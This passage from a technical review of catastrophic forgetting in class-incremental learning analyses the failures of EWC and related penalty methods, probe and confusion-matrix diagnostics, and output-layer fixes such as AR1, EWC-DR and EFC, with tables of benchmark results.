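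These differences are far too small to explain why EWC collapses when task identity is not given. Van de Ven's group had already used the exact calculation in its 2022 comparison, and EWC still failed.

All five versions are still diagonal, and a diagonal penalty gives the wrong value for the kind of change that a gradient step makes. Suppose the old image in the two-class example has 100 active features, each equal to 1, and every weight of its true class falls by 0.1. The margin falls by 10. The full curvature matrix includes the interactions between the weights and gives a penalty of about 0.5, as before. The diagonal treats the changes as 100 separate small ones and gives

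$$100\times\tfrac12\times0.0099\times0.1^2 \approx 0.005.$$

Such coordinated changes are typical at the output layer because each step changes a class's weights in proportion to the features $h$. A larger $\lambda$ could compensate, but would penalise a change in a single weight a hundred times too heavily.

Kronecker-factored approximations restore many of the missing interactions. *Bayesian Parameter-Efficient Fine-Tuning for Overcoming Catastrophic Forgetting* (2024) explains that they account for how the parameters within each layer vary together, whereas the diagonal approximation treats each parameter separately. They write each layer's block of the matrix as the Kronecker product of two much smaller matrices, one for the layer's inputs and one for its outputs. For a layer with a 400 by 400 weight matrix, this means storing 320,000 numbers instead of 25.6 billion.

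In *Online Structured Laplace Approximations For Overcoming Catastrophic Forgetting* (2018), Ritter, Botev and Barber used this curvature in a recursive penalty that kept accuracy above 90% over 50 Permuted MNIST tasks, substantially better than related methods. Each task contains all ten digits, so no later stage consists only of examples that lower an old class's score. In the experiment by Lesort and colleagues, where new classes arrived over time, Kronecker-factored EWC performed far worse than replay.

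### Interference that differs from one example to the next

De Haan and colleagues argue that no improvement in the curvature can solve the problem. The interference $G_{A\leftarrow B}(x)$ depends on the features of the new image $x$, but a parameter penalty $R(\theta)$ has only one gradient at any given $\theta$. If two images $x_1$ and $x_2$ produce different interference, $\nabla R(\theta)$ cannot equal both $-G_{A\leftarrow B}(x_1)$ and $-G_{A\leftarrow B}(x_2)$, so the penalty cannot cancel the interference for every image. It also cannot filter out the harmful part of the gradient, because it only adds a term to a gradient that already mixes useful and harmful parts.

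De Haan and colleagues tested the prediction on two tasks of Split MNIST without task identity, using a network with two hidden layers of 64 units. The network has about 55,000 parameters, few enough to compute the full Fisher matrix, which has about three billion entries. They compared four methods, all starting from the same solution to the first task: unprotected training, ordinary EWC, EWC with the full Fisher matrix, and their own method, EFC, which applies the protection separately to each example. They adjusted the training so that every method reached 90% accuracy on the second task after the same number of steps.

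The diagonal was a crude summary of the full matrix, scoring about 0.09 on a similarity scale where 1 means identical up to a constant factor. But the full matrix failed too. For every method except EFC, the loss on all the classes together fell, levelled off and then rose again while the network kept improving on the second task. Missing interactions between parameters therefore cannot be the whole reason EWC fails.

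The lemma about cancellation is correct but does not establish what the authors conclude from it. Training follows the average gradient over many examples, and the parameters stop changing when

$$\mathbb{E}_x\big[G_B(x) + G_{A\leftarrow B}(x)\big] + \nabla R(\theta) = 0,$$

a condition that de Haan and colleagues state themselves. Only the averages have to balance. Joint training does not cancel the interference image by image either. Its extra term is the gradient of the loss on the old data, which at any given $\theta$ is also a single vector, yet joint training succeeds. If the lemma ruled out every parameter penalty, it would rule out the exact one, which gives the same average gradient as joint training. The variation between examples does add noise when training uses small batches, but replay has that noise as well.

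A short calculation shows what the rising loss in the experiment does imply. Write $L_A$ and $L_B$ for the losses on the two tasks with all classes competing. If training follows the gradient of $L_B + R$ in very small steps, the combined loss changes at the rate

$$\frac{d}{dt}(L_A+L_B) = -\big(\nabla L_A+\nabla L_B\big)\cdot\big(\nabla R+\nabla L_B\big).$$

For an exact penalty, $\nabla R$ equals $\nabla L_A$ and the right-hand side is minus a squared length, so the combined loss can never rise. If it does rise, $\nabla R$ must differ from $\nabla L_A$. Even the full Fisher matrix gives only a quadratic approximation at one point. In the example with a margin of 4.6, after the margin had fallen by 10, a real old image would exert a restoring force of 0.995, about ten times the penalty's 0.099. De Haan and colleagues point out that a curvature matrix stored at $\theta^*_A$ no longer describes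 the old loss well once the parameters have moved away.

It is unclear how far the result extends, because the test covers only one small network and two tasks. Requiring equal progress on the second task also probably excludes very strong penalties, which would have slowed that progress. The paper does not state which output units were active when the Fisher matrix was computed. If only the first task's units were active, the matrix contains no information about how old images score on the new classes, and the full matrix would have failed for that reason alone. If all the units were active, the matrix contains that information, but the relevant entries are close to zero wherever the network had already learned to give the new classes almost no probability.

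## Measurements of where trained networks go wrong

If training on new classes pushes down the scores of old ones, the finished network should mistake old images for new classes. Low accuracy alone does not prove that it does, because the hidden layers could also have lost the features of the old classes or never learned features that separate old from new. Several groups have examined trained networks to distinguish these cases.

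### Confusion matrices

A confusion matrix has a row for each true class and a column for each class the network can choose. Each entry gives the share of the row's images that the network assigned to the column's class, so correct answers lie on the diagonal. If the classes are listed in the order of training, each entry to the right of the diagonal gives the share of images that the network mistook for a particular later class.

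De Haan and colleagues plotted confusion matrices for Split MNIST without the task identity. Online EWC assigned nearly every image to one of the last two digits, and its accuracy on the first four tasks was close to zero, consistent with the 20% scores in the controlled comparisons. DER++, a replay method that stored 200 images, scored 71.1%, with correct answers spread over all ten digits. The group's own method, EFC, mistook old digits for newer ones and newer digits for older ones.

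Maltoni and Lomonaco plotted a confusion matrix after every stage of training, because a single matrix from the end does not show whether the network forgot a class or never learned it. They used CORe50, a collection of video frames of 50 objects, with ten objects in the first stage and five in each of the next eight. The network was CaffeNet, with convolutional layers pretrained on ImageNet. Under fine-tuning, a vertical band moves from left to right across the matrices, always covering the classes of the latest stage.

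In their matrices for LwF, the network kept the old classes and learned the new ones when the weight $\lambda$ on the old network's outputs grew from stage to stage. A constant $\lambda$ of 0.5 suited the second and third stages but was too weak afterwards, so the network forgot too much. A constant 0.8 was too strong, and the network learned the classes of the second to sixth stages poorly. Across a sequence of matrices, a class that the network forgets has a strong diagonal entry at first and loses it later, while a class that it never learns because the penalty is excessive has no strong entry at any stage.

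A vertical band can have causes other than too weak a penalty. EWC tended to use up CaffeNet's capacity after five or six stages, because few weights remained free to move. In one run, a sharp band appeared at the right edge after the ninth stage. Maltoni and Lomonaco attribute this to training too hard on the last classes for the remaining capacity.

Masana and colleagues found the same bias towards the last task on CIFAR-100, and storing 2,000 old images visibly reduced it. They also list drift in the weights, drift in the activations, and a lack of features that distinguish classes from different tasks as causes of failure. Any of these causes can make the network assign an image from an old task to a new class, so the confusion matrix cannot show which one is responsible.

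### Refitting the output layer

A more specific test freezes the hidden layers and replaces the output layer with a new one, called a linear probe, trained on labelled images of the old classes. If the probe does well where the original network failed, the features still carry the necessary information, but the old output layer no longer fits them. Davari, Asadi and colleagues (2022), in *Probing Representation Forgetting in Supervised and Unsupervised Continual Learning*, give the extreme example of training that only changes the order of the features. The old output layer would then fail completely, although the features would hold the same information as before.

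An 18-layer residual network was trained on the ten tasks of CIFAR-100 with the task identity given, and its accuracy on the ten classes of the first task was tracked. The figures are percentages.

| Method | Original output layer, after task 1 | Original output layer, after task 10 | Refitted output layer, after task 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning | 82.2 | 20.8 | 64.8 |
| LwF | 82.1 | 36.2 | 70.1 |
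| Replay, 5 images per class | 82.7 | 52.1 | 74.2 |
| Replay, 20 images per class | 82.4 | 61.3 | 76.0 |

Fine-tuning lost 61.4 points, and refitting the output layer recovered 44.0 of them, or 72%. For LwF, refitting recovered 74% of the loss. The gap between the best and worst methods was 40 points with their original output layers and only 11 with refitted ones.

A bias towards recent classes cannot explain the accuracy recovered by refitting the output layer, because the network chose only among the first task's classes. Later training had changed the features, while the first task's output weights stayed fitted to the old ones. Class-incremental learning suffers from both this mismatch and the bias. With fine-tuning, a network four times as wide preserved more useful features, which raised the score with a refitted output layer from 64.8% to 70.5%, but the score with the original layer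 rose by only 0.4 points.

Davari and colleagues tested EWC on a different task sequence, ImageNet followed by indoor scenes, birds and flowers. With a strong penalty, EWC preserved the ImageNet features better than any other method they tried, but the penalty also hindered new learning. Immediately after training on the birds, EWC reached only 38.3% accuracy on them, compared with 54.5% for fine-tuning.

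More recent work has examined how the features move. Filus, Corizzo and colleagues (2026), in *Lost or Hidden?*, fitted a probe right after each task and then applied the same probe to the features of later networks. On ten tasks from Tiny-ImageNet, its accuracy soon fell to slightly above zero under fine-tuning and EWC. They then used old images to fit a linear map from the later features $h_{\text{new}}$ back to the earlier ones,

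$$\min_{W,b}\; \mathbb{E}_{x\ \text{old}}\,\lVert W h_{\text{new}}(x) + b - h_{\text{old}}(x)\rVert^2.$$

With this map, the old probe regained most of its accuracy. In the two-task experiments, accuracy recovered fully only for LwF, which suggests that the other methods had also lost some information. A simple nonlinear map gave no significant improvement.

Most of the drift was therefore a linear change, which a refitted output layer can absorb. All of these tests gave the network the task identity. The comparison with EWC is weak because the EWC network scored only 72.3% on the first half of CIFAR-10 before any penalty applied, while the other networks scored over 91%. Its training settings presumably differed.

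### Which layers change

In *Anatomy of Catastrophic Forgetting*, Ramasesh, Dyer and Raghu (2020) measured how much each layer of a network changes when it learns a second task. They split CIFAR-10 into two five-class tasks, each with its own output layer, and trained three kinds of convolutional network. They compared each layer's features before and after the second task using centred kernel alignment, a similarity score from 0 to 1. The layers near the input hardly changed, while the higher layers changed a great deal.

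Two interventions supported this result. Freezing the lowest layers during the second task had little effect on how well the network learned it. Resetting the highest layers to their earlier values after the second task restored much of the accuracy on the first task, whereas resetting the lowest layers helped much less. Stronger EWC penalties and more replay kept the higher layers more stable. The higher layers also changed most in an experiment with a shared output layer, but in that experiment the classes stayed the same and only the kinds of image within them changed.

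Davari and colleagues repeated the two-task experiment with probes at several depths. Their results for the residual network, beside the similarity scores from the earlier study, show that a large change need not destroy much information:

| Block | Probe accuracy after task 1 | Probe accuracy after task 2 | Similarity |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (lowest) | 63.5% | 64.6% | 0.97 |
| 3 | 77.6% | 76.5% | 0.78 |
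| 4 | 80.1% | 79.0% | 0.31 |
| 5 (highest) | 85.8% | 80.1% | 0.22 |

At the highest block, the similarity fell to 0.22, but the probe's accuracy fell by only 5.7 points. The network's own accuracy fell from about 85% to 63.6%. Both studies found the most damage near the output. Their estimates of its severity differ because the similarity score also falls when changes are harmless.

Maltoni and Lomonaco found that fine-tuning changed CaffeNet's weights substantially in every layer and at every stage. With a penalty, the changes became smaller from one stage to the next and occurred mostly in the top layers. Removing two fully connected layers below the output improved EWC by a few percentage points, even though it made the network less powerful. They suggest that weights so close to the output are hard to constrain precisely because they matter to every task.

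Keeping the lower layers stable does not solve the class-incremental problem. De Haan and colleagues used a frozen encoder on CIFAR-10, and EWC still scored 71 points below joint training. That entire gap must have arisen in the single trainable hidden layer and the output layer.

### Dividing the lost accuracy

Let $A_{\text{own}}$ be the accuracy of a network with its own output layer and $A_{\text{refit}}$ its accuracy with an output layer refitted on all classes. Let $A_{\text{saved}}$ be the accuracy of an output layer fitted on the combined features of copies saved after every stage. The gap to joint training then has three parts:

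$$A_{\text{joint}}-A_{\text{own}} = (A_{\text{refit}}-A_{\text{own}}) + (A_{\text{saved}}-A_{\text{refit}}) + (A_{\text{joint}}-A_{\text{saved}}).$$

The first difference measures errors in the output layer, both biased scores and weights that no longer fit the features. The second measures features the network had and lost, and the third measures features that no stage produced. None of these groups measured all three for a penalty method in class-incremental learning, so the figures come from different settings. One estimate for score bias alone comes from the rescaling experiment by Kim and colleagues, where making the tasks' scores comparable gained 6.5 points on CIFAR-100.

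Hess, Jha and colleagues (2026), in *Forgetting, plasticity, and co-observation*, measured the second and third differences. They randomly split each dataset into four parts, each containing every class. Besides ordinary joint training, they trained a network in four stages, each on all the data seen so far. This network always has access to old data, but it does lose plasticity, meaning that its ability to learn declines after long training. The table gives the accuracy of probes fitted on all the data. The last column is for a vision transformer trained with I-JEPA, a method that learns image features without labels.

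| Training | CIFAR-100, residual network | ImageNet-100, residual network | ImageNet-100, I-JEPA |
|---|---|---|---|
| In stages, no protection | 64.6% | 78.3% | 53.8% |
| Saved copies combined | 70.4% | 80.6% | 59.8% |
| In stages, on all data so far | 74.3% | 82.8% | 62.6% |
| Joint, from scratch | 75.2% | 83.7% | 69.4% |

On CIFAR-100, the network lost 5.8 points from forgetting features, 3.9 from never being trained on the data together, and the remaining 0.9 from loss of plasticity. The proportions depend on the model. With I-JEPA, loss of plasticity was the largest of the three, at 6.7 points. The combined copies have four times as many features as one network, but compressing them to the original number changed the CIFAR-100 result by only 0.1 points.

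LwF reached 79.9% on ImageNet-100, close to the combined copies. Its penalty preserved features almost as well as saving every copy, but did not add the missing ones. Replay with the largest memory reached 81.3%, closing about a third of the remaining gap to training on all data so far. Every part of the data contained all the classes, so features can be missing even when there are no new classes to tell from old ones. Class-incremental learning probably makes the shortage worse, since many pairs of classes never occur in the same stage.

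Soutif-Cormerais, Masana and colleagues (2021), in *On the importance of cross-task features for class-incremental learning*, more directly tested the features that separate classes of different tasks. They trained two versions of a replay network on CIFAR-100. One used a softmax over all the classes seen so far, and the other used a separate softmax for each task, so its loss never rewarded features that distinguish classes of different tasks. They then froze the hidden layers of both versions and refitted the output layer over all classes on a balanced set of stored images.

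| Softmax used to train the features | 10 tasks, 20 stored images per class | 10 tasks, all images stored | 20 tasks, 20 stored images per class | 20 tasks, all images stored |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All classes | 40.6% | 66.8% | 34.2% | 67.0% |
| Separate for each task | 34.8% | 56.6% | 26.8% | 51.8% |

With ten tasks and all images stored, not training the network to compare classes from different tasks lowered accuracy by 10.2 points. The network still reached 56.6% on 100 classes, so features learned within tasks also separated many classes of different tasks. This weakens the colour example by Lesort and colleagues, since natural photographs evidently require more varied features. With twenty tasks, when the network compared only five classes in each, the drop grew to 15.2 points.

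Storing all the images instead of 20 per class added 21.8 points, even with separate softmaxes. Soutif-Cormerais and colleagues conclude that features that distinguish classes from different tasks are not the main problem, and suggest that poor transfer of knowledge between tasks is a likely cause. But the extra images also gave the output layer far more training data, so the gain does not reflect feature quality alone.

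They also argue that forgetting is not the main cause of low accuracy. The usual measure counts a drop in an old task's accuracy as forgetting even when it happens because the network has more classes to choose from. Their alternative, *cumulative forgetting*, tests the network on the first $k$ tasks together and lets it choose only among those tasks' classes, even after it has learned others. With ten tasks and 20 stored images per class, average forgetting was 28.8 points by the usual measure and 0.4 by theirs.

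The cumulative forgetting measure can miss real losses. Suppose that after the second stage of Split MNIST a network labels every image a 2 or a 3 and scores 50% on the first four digits. If it still scores 50% on those digits three stages later, its cumulative forgetting for them is zero, although it stopped recognising 0s and 1s during the second stage. The networks in the experiment also had stored images and a rebalanced output layer, so the result does not show that forgetting is negligible for EWC or SI.

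### Why probes overstate what the network can use

Fitting a probe requires labelled images of the old classes, which a penalty method does not have. If the probe covers all classes, its training also compares old images with classes that arrived later, which the original training did not do. Good accuracy then shows that some output layer could separate the classes on these features, but the original training had no way to find it. Davari and colleagues probe one task at a time, so their 64.8% does not show whether the features separate the first task from the other nine. They name the lack of class-incremental tests as a limitation.

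Some probes also use features that the output layer never receives. Ramasesh and colleagues fitted a linear model to activations from throughout the network. The residual network's accuracy on the first task had fallen from 77.1% to 59.2%, but the linear model reached 75.9%. After the second task, however, the linear model relied more on earlier layers, while the network's output layer receives only the last layer's activations.

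A probe can also score fairly well on features that were not learned from the old task. In the same experiment, a linear model on the activations of an untrained residual network scored 42.0% on five classes, where guessing gives 20%. Later tasks can also add useful features, which may be why accuracy rose by 1.1 points in the lowest block of the network that Davari and colleagues probed. Probe accuracy therefore measures how useful the features are now, not how much the network has retained.

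*Erased, but Not Gone* (2026) reports a similar effect in machine unlearning, where methods try to remove a class from a trained network. Several methods reduced the network's accuracy on the class to zero, but a linear probe could still identify the class from the features. In continual learning, the accuracy of a linear probe fitted on all classes is roughly the highest accuracy that repairing only the output layer could achieve.

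## Experiments that change the output layer or the penalty without storing old data

A shared output layer lets new examples lower the scores of old classes, and EWC's importance estimates do little to protect confident predictions from such changes. Fixing only one of these faults helps show how much each contributes to forgetting. Several groups have tried such fixes without storing old images.

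### Training fresh output weights for every batch

Maltoni and Lomonaco began with their simplest method, CWR (copy weights with re-init), which keeps two sets of output weights. It trains the temporary set and uses the consolidated set to classify test images. When a new batch of classes arrives, CWR adds output units for them, resets all the temporary weights to random values and trains on the batch. It then copies the temporary weights for that batch's classes into the consolidated set, multiplied by a factor that corrects for unequal batches. CWR trains the hidden layers on the first batch only, then freezes them.

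The old classes' units still exist while a later batch trains, and new images can lower their scores. But this changes only temporary weights, which CWR overwrites before the next batch. The consolidated weights of an old class stay as they were when its own batch ended. Maltoni and Lomonaco found that starting afresh worked better than keeping the old classes' trained weights in the layer, whether those weights were frozen or tuned further.

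Their second method, CWR+, changes two details. The temporary weights start at zero, because even small random values can make the softmax favour a wrong class in the first steps, and correcting that error changes the weights more than necessary. Zero weights would stop a hidden layer from learning, but the gradient of an output weight is $(p_k-y_k)h_j$, which doesn't depend on the weight itself. CWR+ also replaces the hand-tuned factor with a subtraction. If $t_k$ stands for the temporary weights of class $k$ and $\bar t$ for their average value, the method stores

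$$c_k = t_k - \bar t.$$

Subtracting the average can only have an effect if the average is taken over just the classes in the current batch. Each gradient step changes the weights of all the classes in the softmax by amounts that sum to zero, so if the weights start at zero, their average over all those classes stays at zero.

AR1 combines this output layer with an SI penalty on the hidden weights, which keep changing after the first batch instead of being frozen. After each batch it stores the centred output weights, updates the SI importances and moves the penalty's anchor to the current hidden weights. Maltoni and Lomonaco also tried EWC and LwF in place of SI. EWC helped about as much, but LwF added little, perhaps because it acts mostly on the output layer, which CWR+ already handles separately. SI had sometimes been unstable alone but was stable and easy to tune in this combination.

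### Results on CORe50 and iCIFAR-100

In the CORe50 experiment, the 50 objects arrived in nine batches, with 2,400 training frames and 900 test frames per object. The test always covered all 50 objects, including those the network had not yet been trained on. A network that has learned the first ten perfectly therefore scores 20%, and its accuracy should rise with every batch. Maltoni and Lomonaco averaged ten runs with different batch orders and tuned each method on the first run.

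Fine-tuning scored 17–20% after the first batch, then fell to about 10%, the share made up by the five newest objects. AR1 ended at about 70% with GoogLeNet, a deeper network than CaffeNet, while training on all the data at once reached 91.3%. AR1 therefore closed about three quarters of the gap between fine-tuning and joint training. CWR+, which freezes its hidden layers after the first batch, also beat EWC, LwF and SI with GoogLeNet.

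EWC and LwF had some success in this experiment. EWC kept learning new objects throughout the sequence with GoogLeNet but levelled off after a few batches with CaffeNet. LwF did well with CaffeNet and moderately well with GoogLeNet, where its accuracy dropped by a few points in the last batches. A stronger LwF penalty removed that drop, but accuracy never rose above 32%, so Maltoni and Lomonaco went back to the weaker one.

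These results depended on favourable conditions. The networks started from ImageNet weights and trained for only a few passes through each batch. Early stopping probably helped because each further step on new images can lower the old classes' scores. Maltoni and Lomonaco also rescaled the importances. For SI, they made the first batch contribute less than later ones, since most of the network's weights change more when it adapts from ImageNet to CORe50 than between CORe50 batches. In their original forms, the penalty methods either could not learn consistently across the batches or forgot too much.

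The second benchmark, iCIFAR-100, splits CIFAR-100 into ten batches of ten classes. The network had four convolutional and two fully connected layers, was pretrained on CIFAR-10, and reached only about 51% accuracy when trained on all the data at once. AR1 again did best. EWC and LwF forgot less than fine-tuning but still performed poorly, and SI was unstable. When the test covered all 100 classes from the start, the three penalty methods stopped improving after six or seven batches, while CWR, CWR+ and AR1 continued to improve.

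Khademi Nori and Kim report weaker results for the same three methods. The table gives their class-incremental accuracy in per cent, averaged over ten runs.

| Method | Hidden layers after the first task | MNIST | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | CORe50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CWR | Frozen | 31.0 | 18.6 | 22.0 | 40.1 |
| CWR+ | Frozen | 39.0 | 22.7 | 9.3 | 40.8 |
| AR1 | SI penalty | 49.4 | 25.1 | 21.0 | 44.1 |

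On MNIST, AR1 scores more than twice the 21.2% that SI alone reached in the 2022 comparison, although the two experiments may differ in other ways. Protecting the output weights therefore appears to recover a substantial part of the lost accuracy, but the network still misclassifies half the digits. CWR+ does much worse than CWR on CIFAR-100, although Maltoni and Lomonaco found it slightly better on that dataset, so centring and zero initialisation don't help reliably.

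AR1's CORe50 scores of 70% and 44.1% may come from different tests. Van de Ven, Li and Tolias (2021), in *Class-Incremental Learning with Generative Classifiers*, use a version of CORe50 with ten classes in five tasks and train on each image once, one at a time. They also warn that methods of this kind need explicit task boundaries, a suitable pretrained network, or both.

Small choices at the output layer can matter as much as the choice of penalty. Maltoni and Lomonaco found that CWR+ scored up to 6–7 points higher on CORe50 when all 50 output units were present from the first batch than when the layer grew. They attribute the difference to the first steps of training. If the weights start at zero and there are $n$ output units, every class has probability $1/n$. Training on an image then raises the score of its own class with strength $1-1/n$ and lowers the score of each other class with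 strength $1/n$. These strengths are 0.93 and 0.07 with 15 units, and 0.98 and 0.02 with 50. With more units, the early weights of a class therefore depend less on which other classes are in its batch, which may make classes from different batches easier to compare.

### Restricting the softmax to the new classes

A simpler way to protect old output weights is to leave the old classes out of the softmax during training:

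$$p(o \mid x) = \frac{e^{z_o}}{\sum_{j\ \text{in the current task}} e^{z_j}}.$$

Like separate output layers, the "labels trick" stops new images from pushing down the output weights of old classes. Van de Ven, Li and Tolias take the name from earlier work. At test time, all classes compete as usual. The hidden layers still change during training, which changes the features that the old weights receive.

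Van de Ven and colleagues point out that the restricted softmax does not train the network to separate classes that belong to different tasks. A shared softmax at least trains it not to mistake a new digit for an old one.

The loss then does not put the scores of different tasks on a common scale. Adding 10 to the logits of both 8 and 9 leaves the loss of the last task unchanged, because their difference stays the same, but it could make the network label every test image an 8 or a 9. The network is trained much like a multi-head network but tested without the task identity that a multi-head network needs.

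The restriction alone seems to achieve little. In the CIFAR-100 experiments of Masana and colleagues, keeping the output weights of old classes unchanged improved fine-tuning by only about two points. Combining the restriction with ordinary EWC doesn't seem to help much either. PyCIL, the library Liu and Chang built their experiments on, uses the restricted softmax in its EWC code, so from the second task on, the classification loss covers only the new classes' logits, and the code adds the usual penalty.

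In Liu and Chang's experiments, EWC ended at 10.62% accuracy on ten equal tasks of CIFAR-100. Perfect accuracy on the last ten classes and none on the other 90 would give 10%. The average doesn't show which images the network got right, but it leaves little room for the network to have both learned the new classes well and remembered the old ones well. If their EWC baseline kept PyCIL's loss, removing the direct push on old output weights was not enough to achieve both.

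This choice of loss complicates comparisons between papers. Van de Ven notes that the original EWC paper did not describe the implementation well and came with no official code. CapyMOA, a library for learning from data streams, has optional masking for EWC training, which is off by default. Two papers can therefore both report results for "EWC" even though only one included the old classes' outputs in the training loss.

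The shared softmax becomes useful again when old examples are stored. In LibContinual's implementation of iCaRL (*icarl.py*), all classes seen so far compete in the classification loss. Training on stored images of old classes can then raise those classes' scores again, which EWC can't do because it stores no images.

### Computing importance with reversed logits

Liu and Chang changed the importance estimate and kept the quadratic penalty. Their 2026 method, EWC-DR (for "done right"), addresses the very small importances that EWC assigns after confident predictions. After training on a task, it reverses the sign of every logit before applying the softmax:

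$$\tilde p_k = \frac{e^{-z_k}}{\sum_j e^{-z_j}}.$$

It then computes the cross-entropy loss with the true labels, takes the gradient for every parameter and squares it. The reversal applies only to this calculation, and the network trains and classifies with its ordinary logits.

For the output weight from feature $j$ to class $k$, an image contributes an importance of

$$(y_k-\tilde p_k)^2 h_j^2.$$

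If the network is confident in the true class, its logit is high and its reversed probability is close to zero. The factor $(1-\tilde p_k)^2$ is then close to one. With two competing classes, the importance of the true class's weights compares with EWC's usual version, the empirical Fisher, as follows:

| Probability of the true class | Empirical Fisher, divided by $h_j^2$ | Reversed logits, divided by $h_j^2$ |
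|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.98 | 0.0001 |
| 50% | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| 90% | 0.01 | 0.81 |
| 99% | 0.0001 | 0.98 |
| 99.9% | 0.000001 | 0.998 |

The reversal gives the most weight to examples that the network has learned well. A mislabelled image contributes almost nothing if the network gives its assigned label a probability of 1%, whereas Wiest found that such images can dominate the empirical Fisher.

EWC-DR's reversed importance greatly overestimates curvature. When the model is 99% confident, the true curvature is 0.0099, and the reversed importance is about a hundred times too large. The exact Fisher describes the old loss much better for small changes. EWC-DR works as a heuristic that holds well-learned weights in place, which can still help because the changes that make the model forget old classes are often large.

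Liu and Chang argue that the reversal concentrates importance on the true class and protects the others very little, but this isn't guaranteed. When the true class's reversed probability is near zero, the wrong classes share nearly all of the total, and the one with the lowest logit gets the largest share. With two classes, the wrong class gets exactly as much importance as the right one. This resembles the redundant protection that Liu and Chang criticise in MAS.

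Their measurements on CIFAR-100 suggest that the effect is moderate in practice. For images of one class, they summed the importance of the output weights leading to that class and to four others. The total was 0.39 for EWC, 76.8 for MAS and 66.9 for EWC-DR. The true class accounted for 56% of the total with EWC, 33% with MAS and 62% with EWC-DR. At the output layer, EWC-DR therefore distributes importance among these classes much as EWC does, but its total is about 170 times larger.

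A larger penalty strength $\lambda$ would also multiply EWC's importances. Liu and Chang varied $\lambda$ from 1,000 to 50,000 for EWC-DR and found the best accuracy at about 10,000 to 20,000, but they report no such search for ordinary EWC. Van de Ven had found that the best $\lambda$ can differ by orders of magnitude between versions of the Fisher calculation. Part of EWC-DR's advantage could therefore come from a stronger penalty. But a larger $\lambda$ would not change the relative weight of confident and uncertain examples, so it could not reproduce the whole effect.

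### How a large first task flatters a rigid network

Liu and Chang trained an 18-layer residual network from scratch and averaged the results of three runs. In one version, all tasks had the same number of classes. In the other, the first task had 50 of the 100 classes, and the rest were split into five tasks of ten classes or ten tasks of five. The longest sequence instead started with 40 classes, followed by twenty tasks of three. The table gives the final class-incremental accuracy on CIFAR-100 in per cent.

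| Method | 5 equal tasks | 10 equal tasks | 20 equal tasks | Large first task, then 5 | Large first task, then 10 | Large first task, then 20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EWC | 17.80 | 10.62 | 5.48 | 14.61 | 11.53 | 6.20 |
| Online EWC | 26.13 | 17.45 | 11.52 | 29.70 | 26.36 | 17.63 |
| SI | 13.10 | 9.91 | 7.98 | 19.26 | 11.33 | 5.62 |
| MAS | 29.45 | 23.41 | 13.24 | 35.37 | 29.09 | 19.98 |
| EWC-DR | 46.89 | 29.41 | 18.00 | 50.23 | 44.88 | 35.86 |

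A large first task raises the final score of a rigid network. Suppose a network reaches 80% accuracy on its first task and then never changes. If that task contains 50 of the 100 classes, the final score is 40%, although the network has learned nothing from later tasks. With the same first-task accuracy, it would score 16% if the classes were split into five equal tasks and 4% if they were split into twenty. A large first task also lets the network learn more varied features before the penalty starts to restrict it.

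With 40 initial classes, EWC-DR's 35.86% could come entirely from the first task. Equal splits give stronger evidence that EWC-DR both learns and remembers. Each of five equal tasks can contribute at most 20 points, so a score of 46.89% requires correct answers from at least three of them. When the dataset used in the 40-class test is split into twenty equal tasks, accuracy is about half as high, at 18.00%, but each task can contribute at most 5 points, so this score requires correct answers from at least four.

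The other datasets show a similar pattern. On a 100-class subset of ImageNet split into five equal tasks, EWC-DR scored 54.80%, MAS 45.33% and EWC 20.78%. On Tiny-ImageNet, EWC-DR led online EWC by 4.7 points with five equal tasks but by 1.1 points with twenty, where both methods scored below 13%.

Liu and Chang also compare EWC-DR with FeTrIL and PASS, two methods designed for class-incremental learning without stored images. They report average incremental accuracy, the mean of the scores after every stage, including the high accuracy on the first task. In a single run with five equal tasks of CIFAR-100, EWC-DR averaged 61.5%, FeTrIL 60.4% and PASS 63.4%. With twenty tasks, EWC-DR averaged 35.3%, FeTrIL 43.2% and PASS 41.8%. The comparison supports Liu and Chang's own description of EWC-DR as a competitive baseline rather than the best available method.

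### Protecting neural activities instead of parameters

Equilibrium Fisher Control (EFC), which de Haan and colleagues introduced in 2026, moves the protection from the loss to the network's activities. Its correction to a weight depends on whether the current image uses that weight, whereas EWC adds the same correction for every image.

Each unit $k$ receives a preservation signal,

$$\gamma_k = -\beta \sum_i F_{ki}\,(\theta_{ki}-\theta^*_{ki})\,\phi_i,$$

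where $\phi_i$ is the activity of input unit $i$, $\theta_{ki}$ is the weight from $i$ to $k$, $F_{ki}$ is its diagonal Fisher information and $\beta$ sets the strength. The minus sign makes the signal oppose the change in the weight. For example, let $\beta = 1$ and suppose a weight with $F = 4$ has grown by 0.1. If its input has an activity of 1, it contributes $-0.4$ to the signal. If the input is inactive, it contributes nothing. EWC with $\lambda = 1$ would pull on the weight with a force of 0.4 in both cases.

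For each new image, a controller also sends the units a learning signal $\psi$ that drives the network towards the correct output. The network runs until its activities settle at

$$\phi = e^{\psi+\gamma}\odot f(\phi,\theta),$$

where $f$ gives the ordinary activity of each unit and $\odot$ means multiplying unit by unit. A preservation signal of $-0.4$ alone would reduce a unit's activity to 67% of its ordinary value. If learning requires more activity, $\psi$ has to work against this reduction. Only after the activities have settled does the method change the weights, so that the network will need a smaller learning signal next time. De Haan and colleagues argue that this makes learning favour changes that interfere less with the old task.

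They used EFC in the same tests as EWC, with these class-incremental accuracies in per cent:

| Dataset | EWC | EFC | Joint training | Share of the gap from fine-tuning to joint training that EFC covers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Split MNIST | 19.8 | 51.4 | 98.2 | 41% |
| Split CIFAR-10 | 20.9 | 50.2 | 92.2 | 42% |
| Split Tiny-ImageNet | 4.6 | 8.8 | 60.0 | 9% |

The improvement was large on the ten-class datasets and small on the 200 classes of Tiny-ImageNet. Results also varied a lot between runs, with standard deviations of 4.8 points on Split MNIST and 7.0 on CIFAR-10. EFC scored lower than replay with 200 stored images on all three datasets. When the task identity was available, EFC led EWC by at most 3 points, so nearly all of its benefit comes from better distinguishing classes that belong to different tasks.

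EFC adds the preservation signal and also replaces the ordinary learning rule with one that minimises the controller's effort. The main comparison doesn't test this learning rule without the preservation signal, so the scores don't show how much each change contributes. AR1 reached a similar score without filtering each example. In Khademi Nori and Kim's results, it scored 49.4% on MNIST by separating the output weights and adding an ordinary SI penalty.

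In the two-task test by de Haan and colleagues, the old task's loss rose about as much with EFC as with EWC using the full Fisher matrix, but its accuracy fell less. They suspect that EFC benefits because its parameter interactions come from the network's current state rather than a stored matrix. However, EFC still stores the old Fisher matrix's diagonal, which becomes outdated as the parameters move.

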